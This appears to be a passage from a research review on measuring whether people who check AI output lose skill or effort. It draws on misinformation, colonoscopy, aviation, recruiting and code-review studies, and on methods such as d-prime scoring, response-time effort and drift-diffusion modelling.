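Fatigue, or irritation at losing the AI, can affect scores on an immediate test, but both should fade within days. A few recent studies waited longer before testing. They all asked people to judge whether claims or news items were true, which is closer to reviewing AI output than solving fractions is.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for four weeks. Talking to an AI improved their judgments by 21 percent while it was available, but their unaided accuracy on new items fell by 15.3 percent over the study. Trattner points out that the study had no comparison group without AI. Accuracy might have fallen because participants became bored or because the later items were harder.

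*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) included comparison groups. One group explored the evidence for a claim with an AI system, a second read the system's verdict, a third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked a claim themselves with the websites and tools they would normally use. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged five new claims without any tools.

| Group | Accuracy right after the session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
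|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with the AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Read the AI's verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Checked a claim themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |

The AI groups' large immediate advantage did not carry over to new claims. But on those claims they did no worse than the people who had read the news, so there is no sign that using the AI had damaged their judgment. A tester who looked only at the AI groups would have seen accuracy fall by more than 20 points and might have taken the drop as evidence of damage.

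The 77.1 percent is only weak evidence that practice without an AI works much better. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 45.8 percent of its members returned, compared with 67 to 75 percent in the other groups. The people who came back may have been unusually keen.

Trattner's experiment also had a delayed test, which 474 of its 552 participants took after about eight days. It compared an AI that gave its answer first with one that made people look at the evidence and commit to a judgment first, but the result was inconclusive.

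In the experiments by Trattner and by Churina and colleagues, participants used the AI in a single session, whereas a doctor may use one every day for years. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues for measuring unaided judgment of new claims months after practice. A skill could more realistically fade over months, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from colonoscopy doctors and airline pilots at work.

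### How precise an unaided score is

Gan and Gan propose a way to score unassisted blocks when the AI is an automated checker that helps people find errors. The tester measures d′ with and without the checker and squares both values, because the d′² values of two independent sources of evidence can be added together.

In the worked example, staff with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent catch 50 percent of errors on their own and 91.1 percent with the checker. Their d′ is 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker, so d′² is 2.71 and 8.96. The checker contributes the difference, 6.25. People with no training in the task would score 0.25, so the staff's acquired skill accounts for 2.46 of the 2.71. To catch 90 percent of errors without the checker, they would need 8.31 from acquired skill, about 3.4 times as much.

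The same method can help detect deference if the tester also scores the checker alone. In this example, the checker should score 6.25. Staff who copied it would score the same instead of 8.96, and would catch about 80 percent of errors instead of 91. A shortfall like this also arises when people and the checker rely on the same evidence, or when the checker gives only a pass or fail, so it doesn't prove deference.

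These scores are imprecise. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases measures the staff's unaided d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the correct cases, because a false-alarm rate of 5 percent means only about five false alarms in 100. With 400 correct cases, the standard error drops to 0.16.

Detecting skill loss means comparing two such scores, and the measurement error in both adds to the uncertainty. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases in each test, d′ must fall by about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a doctor who starts with a d′ of 1.645 and keeps the same false-alarm rate, that means going from catching half of the AI's errors to catching a quarter. Many doctors could therefore lose a worrying amount of skill without it showing in their individual results. With tests of this size, the change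 in one doctor's score has a standard error of about 0.35. Averaging over 25 doctors reduces that to 0.07, although differences between the doctors add some uncertainty.

### Why a low unaided score can still mean low effort

No number of cases will solve the remaining problem, which is visible in Gan and Gan's formula. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

d′² = baseline evidence + N × K + checker's evidence

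where K is the reviewer's skill and N is the number of inspection steps they take, such as looking up a drug in the chart. Switching the checker off removes the last term. Gan and Gan note that only the product of N and K matters, and choose their units so that they can read skill directly from the score. That works if everyone takes the same number of steps every time.

Reviewers who put in less effort take fewer steps. The equation therefore implies that an unaided score measures skill multiplied by effort and cannot separate the two, although Gan and Gan do not draw this conclusion. If the staff in their example lose half of their skill, the 2.46 falls to 1.23 and their catch rate falls from 50 to about 33 percent. The numbers are the same if they keep all of their skill but take half as many steps.

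Gan and Gan acknowledge that testing unaided performance before and after an AI is introduced cannot distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, and they suggest introducing it to teams in random order. Testers can also raise the stakes in the unassisted block, for example by offering doctors a worthwhile bonus for accuracy. If the doctors still score far below their baseline, reduced effort becomes a less plausible explanation. Recording how each doctor worked through the cases, starting with the time spent on each one, can make testers more confident still.

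## Unaided performance among working endoscopists and pilots

Researchers have also measured how well working endoscopists (doctors who do colonoscopies) and airline pilots perform when their automation is off.

### A drop in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the bowel wall while pulling the camera back out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate, or ADR, is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with a higher ADR tend to prevent more cancers.

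An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on the endoscopist's catch rate, which is the share of adenomas they find. The catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how many adenomas the endoscopist missed. Suppose 40 percent of patients have one adenoma each and the rest have none. An endoscopist who catches 71 percent of the adenomas will have an ADR of 28.4 percent. If their catch rate drops to 56 percent, their ADR will drop to 22.4 percent. The ADR will also drop to 22.4 percent if the catch rate stays at 71 percent but only 31.5 percent of patients have an adenoma.

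In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported a drop of exactly this size at four centres in Poland. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. In November and December 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspicious tissue on the live video. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the date of a patient's examination determined whether the software was on. The endoscopists could see on the screen whether it was.

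The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI (795) | After AI (648) |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) |
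| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer | 0.8% (6) | 1.2% (8) |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their former level (0.53 to 0.89). The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it is also unlikely to be due to deference, because the AI was off.

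However, random assignment cannot make the patients of early 2022 comparable to those of autumn 2021, because it only makes days with AI comparable to days without it once the software was in place. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were part of the randomisation.

### Why detection may have fallen

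An endoscopist who has lost perceptual skill will fail to recognise adenomas that are visible on the screen. The best test would be to show endoscopists videos of known adenomas before and after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no such test, and their data make lost skill a doubtful explanation. The endoscopists still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18 percent fewer than in the first, so they had kept practising. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* and suggested that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead.

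Budzyń and colleagues seem to favour less careful inspection as the explanation. They suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Their title refers to deskilling, but this describes reduced effort. The obvious evidence would be a shorter withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. The researchers did not have withdrawal times, and they list this as a limitation. Recordings showing how much of the bowel wall each endoscopist brought into view would be better evidence, since a doctor can withdraw the camera slowly without paying attention.

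A third possibility is that endoscopists carry over a habit from working with the AI. Romańczyk told Michigan Public (2025) that they may be "subconsciously waiting for the green box" that marks a growth. To test this, researchers would have to track endoscopists' eyes with the AI off and compare those who were used to it with those who were not. The Polish study did not track eye movements. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less while the AI was on, but that doesn't show that the habit persists when the AI is off.

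In the colonoscopies with AI, the boxes did appear, so endoscopists who were waiting for them should have done at least as well as before the installation. Their ADR was 25.3 percent (186 of 734), lower than the original 28.4, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, something other than missing cues lowered detection both with and without AI. Endoscopists may have been showing less of the bowel wall to the camera, and the software can mark only what is on the screen. Or the patients may have had fewer adenomas.

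The researchers recorded only some of the relevant patient data, but the differences they recorded in age and sex are too small to explain the 6-percentage-point fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, and this alone should have raised the ADR by about half a percentage point. The second group was also younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger patients. For age to explain the fall, the share of patients over 60 would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points, but the median age fell by only three years.

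Unrecorded differences between the patients are harder to rule out. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture. Knowing why each patient had a colonoscopy would help to check this, but the reason was unknown for 35 percent of patients before the installation and 40 percent after it.

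The average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one gives a little support to this explanation. If the endoscopists had become more likely to miss each adenoma, they would sometimes have found only one in a patient with two or three. By a rough calculation, the average should have fallen from 1.91 to about 1.6 or 1.7. It was 1.92, which is consistent with fewer patients having adenomas and the endoscopists being as good at finding them as before. It is also consistent with the endoscopists rushing some colonoscopies and missing every adenoma in them. The evidence is weak in any case, because the margin of error is just wide enough to include a fall to 1.6.

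Finally, performance may have changed over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Osmani points out that colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. He suggests that a heavier workload could have left the endoscopists tired or short of time. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If these replaced the suspended screening examinations, the total workload may have risen much less. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that did not install AI, which would have been the best safeguard against these problems.

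Some of the steepest declines may be a statistical artefact. ADR fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7 percent. It fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female endoscopists, and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concludes that top performers are at the greatest risk. But as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, a group that starts unusually high will tend to fall back even if nothing has changed, because part of its high score was luck. This can explain why the best centres fell furthest, but not the overall fall, because nobody chose the four centres for their high scores.

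### The published dispute

In a comment accompanying the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London suggested that the fall could reflect weaker visual search habits, altered gaze, poorer pattern recognition and less confidence. Of these, only poorer pattern recognition is clearly a loss of skill. Altered gaze and weaker search could just as well be habits, which an endoscopist could correct quickly once aware of them.

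The other measures did not decline significantly, but this is weaker evidence against skill loss than critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls it difficult to reconcile with genuine skill loss. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20 percent, almost as much as the ADR, and the decline fell short of statistical significance only because the number varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas and cancers did not decline at all, but Siddique notes that large growths are much easier to see. An endoscopist who had become slightly worse at detection, for whatever reason, would miss small growths first.

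Two letters to the journal largely accepted the result but disagreed about what it meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter has the same title as the study, interpret it as "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on the AI's cues might spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing the whole bowel wall or working out which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The Polish data don't show that this reallocation happened, because nobody measured how the endoscopists used their attention.

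Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing in the same issue, were more worried. They argue that endoscopists who use AI end up looking for its markings instead of polyps, and that current systems do not warn them when they withdraw the camera too fast or leave part of the bowel unseen. They also discuss serrated polyps, which can lead to cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The study's ADR left out most of these. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the decline might be larger for serrated polyps, since finding them takes more mental effort, but said this needs testing.

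The reply also makes a weaker claim about the cause than the study's title does. It mentions a possible "automation complacency effect" and describes the study as hypothesis-generating, with trials needed to establish whether the decline is real. Mori repeated the call for more studies in Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* news report.

If the decline is genuine, studies that look only at the period after AI is installed may overstate its benefits. In the months after the installation, the software seems to have raised the ADR from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, but this was no improvement on the 28.4 percent before the installation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking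 whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre in Japan for three years and found no decline in endoscopists' unaided performance. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and its endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with AI to 2,356 patients from the other rooms. They grouped the endoscopists by starting adenoma detection rate (ADR) and tracked each group with a running total that rose when results were better than expected and fell when they were worse. Endoscopists who started with an ADR of at least 25 percent kept improving in the rooms without AI. Those who started lower showed no significant change.

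An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. It contrasts the result with the Polish study and wrongly says that the decline there was worst among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 in that study were highly experienced. The editorial does note that the Japanese study covered only one centre and that its team included developers of the AI system.

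A more serious problem is that every endoscopist in the study was exposed to AI. Without a comparison group that never used it, improvement from three years of experience could hide a moderate harmful effect of AI. Before any matching, the researchers also excluded about 70 percent of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy at the centre.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists in the study had found significantly more cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI than with it. They suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the rates for cancers as 1.8 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it, and for high-grade adenomas as 4.6 and 3.0 percent. The counts it reports differ less, at 31 cancers against 16 and 79 high-grade adenomas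 against 72. Each group had 2,356 patients, so high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in both. The published percentages seem to be shares of the growths found, not of the patients.

The difference in cancers remains. The reply attributes it to unmeasured differences between the patients, and argues that the AI is unlikely to have caused it because the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across and would have been hard to overlook. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the main result, because if matching failed to equalise the number of cancers, it may also have failed to equalise the number of adenomas.

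Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

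| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's polyp detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Norwegian measure ignores polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish decline may have been mostly in small growths. The experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, in which case they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

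The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. A quick recovery would suggest that the Polish endoscopists had changed their habits or effort, because people can change these faster than they can rebuild a lost skill. However, the last phase in Norway averaged 174 colonoscopies per experienced endoscopist, which is enough practice for a slightly weakened skill to return. Comparing the first 20 colonoscopies after the AI's removal with the last 20 would show how fast any recovery was. If detection were back to normal from the first day, lost skill would be a poor explanation.

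The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret because these endoscopists were still learning, and three of them contributed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies to the last phase. Modest gains or losses could easily have gone unnoticed.

Stronger evidence that people forget how to do their jobs comes from much longer periods without practice. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. After they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. More effort alone would not help someone who cannot remember the procedure. The Polish endoscopists, by contrast, had used AI for about three months and on only some of their working days.

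### Pilots in the simulator

Aviation researchers can avoid some of the problems of the colonoscopy studies by using flight simulators. Every pilot can face the same weather and the same instrument failure, so no group gets easier cases. The researchers also know exactly what went wrong and when, and they can watch how each pilot responds.

Casner and colleagues (2014), as summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found that automation left pilots' manual control largely intact but weakened their awareness of their situation, their diagnosis of failures and their decisions about what to do next. These losses are the more worrying part of the result for people who review AI output, because reviewers rarely need manual skill but do need to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is.

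According to the summary, automation also increased mind-wandering. This makes the result harder to classify, because a pilot whose mind wanders may lose track of the aircraft without having lost any skill at following it.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, studied 126 pilots and linked their manual flying performance to how much they had practised recently. Budzyń and colleagues cite this research in their reply as evidence that too much automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding does not contradict Casner and colleagues, since a skill can fade with disuse and still last longer than others. But the link doesn't prove that practice caused the better performance, because pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it more often and may have been better from the start. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign pilots to different amounts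 of practice and test them before and after.

Airlines also test their pilots regularly in check-rides, where an examiner watches the pilot fly and handle emergencies, usually in a simulator. A pilot who fails may have to retrain before flying passengers again. Under the checking model, pilots should make nearly full effort on a check-ride, because an instrument failure is almost certain and missing it could lose them their licence. On an ordinary flight, a failure is very unlikely, so watching for one is seldom worth the effort. The examiner's presence also encourages effort, just as students in Klehe and Anderson's experiment worked harder when they were watched.

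In the Polish study, endoscopists found no adenoma in most patients. An endoscopist who misses one during routine colonoscopy may not learn of it for years, if ever. A low adenoma detection rate (ADR) can therefore reflect the endoscopist's usual effort as well as their ability. A poor check-ride result is better evidence of lost skill, provided the pilot used to pass the same kind of test.

A hospital could come closer to a pilot's check-ride by having endoscopists search recorded colonoscopies for known adenomas while an examiner watches. Everyone would see the same patients, and the examiner could calculate a true catch rate and a false-alarm rate. The recordings would not test camera handling, so someone who recognises every adenoma on video could still miss many during a real procedure by failing to look behind the folds of the bowel.

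Even a check-ride has weaknesses as a test of skill. Pilots usually know the date in advance and can revise, so a good result may show what they can do after a week of preparation rather than without warning. Some may perform worse because they are nervous. A research session in a simulator avoids some of this pressure, but pilots have less reason to try their best because their licence is not at risk.

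An observed test also doesn't rule out habits carried over from assisted work. A pilot who is used to automatic warnings may try hard and still wait too long before checking an instrument. The examiner will see that the pilot missed the failure, but may not know whether the pilot never looked at the instrument or looked at it and didn't realise the reading was wrong.

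## What response times show about effort and ability

An examiner can't always tell whether a reviewer looked at an error they missed, but software can record how long the review took. A doctor who approves a two-page discharge letter four seconds after opening it hasn't checked it, because nobody can compare a drug list with a chart that fast.

### Approvals too fast to be checks

Educational testers have relied on this reasoning for two decades. Pupils who have nothing to gain from a test sometimes click through it without reading the questions. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed an index called response-time effort, which measures how much of a test a person took seriously. It works as follows:

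1. Set a time threshold for each question, below which nobody could have read it and worked out an answer. One common rule is 10 percent of the average time people take. Testers can also plot everyone's times, look for a separate cluster of very fast answers, and put the threshold just above it.
2. Count an answer as a rapid guess if it came faster than the threshold.
3. Divide the number of remaining answers by the total.

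Separate thresholds for each question matter because some questions take much longer to read than others. The chatbot experiment with reading questions used a five-second threshold for all of them, which would miss anyone who waited six seconds and then guessed.

The same index works for reviewers. Here are invented times for a doctor who approves ten letters of different lengths:

| Letter | Threshold (seconds) | Doctor's time (seconds) | Too fast? |
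|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 95 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 140 | No |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 70 | No |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | 88 | No |
| 7 | 18 | 110 | No |
| 8 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| 9 | 20 | 7 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 64 | No |

The doctor spent at least the threshold time on six of the ten letters, so their response-time effort is 0.6. They may have daydreamed through some of those six, so they checked at most 60 percent of the letters.

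This ceiling also helps estimate skill. Suppose the index is 0.6 across 100 letters with planted errors, and the doctor catches 40 of the errors. The doctor checked at most 60 of these letters, so they caught at least 67 percent of the errors in the letters they checked (40 of 60). If they used to catch 90 percent, the fast approvals explain much of the decline but not necessarily all of it. The rest could be lost skill, deference, or skimming that took longer than the threshold.

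The timing of fast approvals also helps explain them. When an exam matters to the people taking it, rapid guesses tend to come at the end, as time runs out, whereas in other exams they are scattered throughout. A doctor whose fast approvals all come in the last ten minutes of a shift may therefore need more time, not motivation.

### The drift-diffusion model

A threshold catches only extreme cases, because a doctor who looks at the drug list for 30 seconds will pass, however little they take in. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, uses the full pattern of response times and errors to estimate how people reach quick decisions.

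Suppose a doctor sees a drug name next to a chart entry and has to decide whether they match. According to the model, the doctor gathers evidence bit by bit. Each bit is noisy, so the running total fluctuates, but on average it moves towards the right answer. The doctor responds when the total reaches either the "match" boundary or the "mismatch" boundary.

Two quantities matter most:

- **The drift rate (v)** is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the right answer. It is high when the evidence is clear and the doctor is good at reading it.
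- **The boundary separation (a)** is the distance between the two boundaries. A cautious doctor sets them far apart and gathers more evidence before deciding.

If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the amount of noise is set to 1, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·v))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Starting halfway means the doctor has no bias towards either answer. A doctor who expects the AI to be right would start closer to "match", which is how the model represents a stricter criterion for flagging errors.

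One hypothetical reviewer is hasty, good at spotting mismatches but quick to stop looking, while a second is rusty, careful but getting less information from each moment of looking.

| Reviewer | Boundary separation (a) | Drift rate (v) | Accuracy | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1.4 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.42 seconds |
| Rusty | 2.8 | 0.5 | 80% | 1.69 seconds |

Both catch about 80 percent of mismatches and wrongly flag about 20 percent of matches, so they also have the same d′ and differ only in their response times.

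If the hasty reviewer became as cautious as the rusty one, their accuracy would rise to 94 percent and they would still need only 1.24 seconds. The rusty reviewer could also reach 94 percent, but only by doubling their boundary separation again and taking about 5 seconds. A reviewer who could no longer tell matches from mismatches at all would have a drift rate of zero and would be right 50 percent of the time, however long they looked.

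### Why a low drift rate doesn't prove lost skill

Drift rate depends on both skill and effort, so a tester can't simply treat drift rate as the measure of skill and boundary separation as the measure of effort. Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* that drift rate reflects a person's ability and how much attention they are paying, and that it can fall when people get tired or lose interest. A tester can use drift rate to measure ability only if attention stays the same.

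Ritz, DeGutis and colleagues (2020), in *An evidence accumulation model of motivational and developmental influences over sustained attention*, show how much incentives can matter. They applied the model to data from 99 people in the city-and-mountain experiments by Esterman's group. Some people had no reward, some had small gains or losses for each response, and some faced a single large loss.

Ritz and colleagues fixed the drift rate at 1 and estimated the noise instead. People with money at stake had less noisy evidence than those without, but the two groups had almost the same boundaries. Noise also increased during the ten minutes in every group except the one facing the large loss. People don't lose the ability to recognize a mountain in ten minutes, so these differences must come from attention.

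Most researchers fix the noise and let the drift rate vary. Converting the results to that scale means dividing both the drift rate and the boundary separation by the noise. If a reward reduced noise by a fifth, both would rise by 25 percent, and people would seem more cautious as well as better at reading the evidence. The finding that incentives improve the evidence therefore holds on either scale, but whether they leave caution unchanged depends on which scale researchers choose.

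The estimates are somewhat uncertain. The model predicted higher accuracy than people achieved, especially on the mountains. The typical participant also got only 3 percent of responses wrong, while Boag and colleagues recommend tasks with error rates of 5 to 35 percent so that there are enough mistakes to fit the model.

A hospital that finds a doctor's drift rate is low should therefore measure it again while offering the doctor a worthwhile bonus. If the rate rises to its former level, the doctor had been paying too little attention. If it stays low although the doctor is clearly trying, lost skill becomes more likely.

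### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on how long people spend on AI-assisted decisions is in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper that first circulated in 2022. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which choices were right.

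Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate their AI was and gave them practice with feedback. Everyone earned their usual hourly rate plus up to 20 dollars for accuracy. The estimates in the table cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

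| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recruiters' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| 100% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The checking model predicts this, since checking is useful more often when the AI makes more errors. The recruiters could not have lost their skills in an hour, so the difference reflects how they chose to work.

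Dell'Acqua goes further and concludes that the better AI made recruiters less accurate because they stopped paying attention. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests. That later summary, which still cites the 2022 version, calls the results "clear and striking", but the difference between 75.4 and 74.4 percent could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI's group did better on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, though that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

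The recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate also don't seem to have reduced their effort. They took about as long as recruiters with no AI, and clicked to reveal about as much information. They would have been right about 85 percent of the time instead of 74 if they had copied every recommendation, so their main problem was overruling good advice too often.

The extra time wasn't all useful, either. In the first half of the scored applications, recruiters with the weaker AI took 12.5 seconds longer than those working alone. In the second half, they took only 7.8 seconds longer but were still more accurate by about the same margin. A manager who saw only the times might have thought they were becoming careless, when they may have become more efficient.

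### Review times for AI-written code

Far larger records exist for programming. On the code-sharing site GitHub, programmers and AI agents submit changes as "pull requests", which someone can review before merging into the main code. The site records when each request arrives and when a reviewer responds.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in 2025 and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, while the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This more than threefold increase in time is not good evidence that reviewers were trying harder.

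But the measured time starts when the AI submits the code, so most of those hours could be waiting time. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading. Their main evidence is that comments per review fell by 22 percent from people's first reviews to their latest, and fell most among reviewers who became more approving.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers have less to comment on when the code is good, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure whether the AI's code had improved. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found no decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were.

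Short times are just as hard to interpret. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex took a tenth as long to close as others, and questions how deeply people reviewed them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that AI-written changes merge faster on average, but suggests that these changes may be smaller and more focused. Changes from four of the five AI agents it studied also received more comments than human-written ones, which one would not expect if everyone were skimming.

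Some pull requests have no recorded review time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, though people may have read some of them without leaving a comment. The trend is also disputed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the level for human-written code. This suggests that oversight was increasing, although some of the paper's comparisons reverse depending on whether the developer who started the AI counts as an independent reviewer.

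None of these studies measured how long people spent reading. A hospital could estimate this by recording when the doctor opens each letter, opens the patient's chart, and switches to another window.

### When times mislead

Even perfectly recorded reading times don't show how carefully a doctor checked a letter. An expert may spot a wrong drug at a glance, so a fast approval above the threshold is not evidence of carelessness. A long reading time may only mean that the doctor answered the phone with the letter still open. Testers should compare reading times with catch rates on planted errors. If a doctor gets faster but catches just as many errors and raises no more false alarms, the faster reading is not a problem.

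Age complicates comparisons between doctors. Ritz and colleagues also analysed more than 21,000 people who did the city-and-mountain task online, and found that older adults generally set wider boundaries. A senior doctor who takes longer than a junior colleague may simply be more cautious, so comparing each doctor with their own earlier results is safer.

Another limitation of the drift-diffusion model is that, as Boag and colleagues explain, it assumes one uninterrupted decision, based on evidence of constant strength, followed by one response. A doctor who reviews a letter makes dozens of decisions, looks things up, and goes back to earlier lines. Fitting the model to the two minutes this takes would produce a drift rate and a boundary separation, but neither would have a clear meaning.

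The tester can avoid this problem by splitting the job into quick decisions, for example by showing one drug and one chart entry at a time and asking whether they match. Some pairs have to be hard enough that doctors make mistakes, and each doctor has to judge many pairs. This can show whether a doctor still recognises a mismatch when shown both entries, but not whether the doctor would have looked at the right line of the chart without being shown it.

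## What eye movements show about missed errors

An eye tracker can show whether the doctor looked at the right line and for how long. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a system in which two infrared lights shine on the reader's eyes, a camera picks up the reflections, and software works out where on the screen the reader is looking.

People's eyes do not glide across a page. They jump several times a second and rest briefly between jumps. Researchers call the rests fixations and the jumps saccades, and use them to calculate several measures:

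- **Fixation rate** is the number of fixations per second.
- **Dwell time** is the total time the eyes rest on one area, such as the name of a drug.
- **Coverage** is the share of an image that lies close enough to a fixation for the person to have seen it properly.

How much of an image counts as examined depends on how close to each spot the radiologist's gaze must land. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite one study of people searching for small growths in the lung that found a useful radius of 3.5 degrees around the point of gaze, or just under 4 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. In another, detection dropped by half at 5 degrees. It is therefore hard to say what percentage of an image a radiologist examined, but easier to say that they examined less of it with AI than without.

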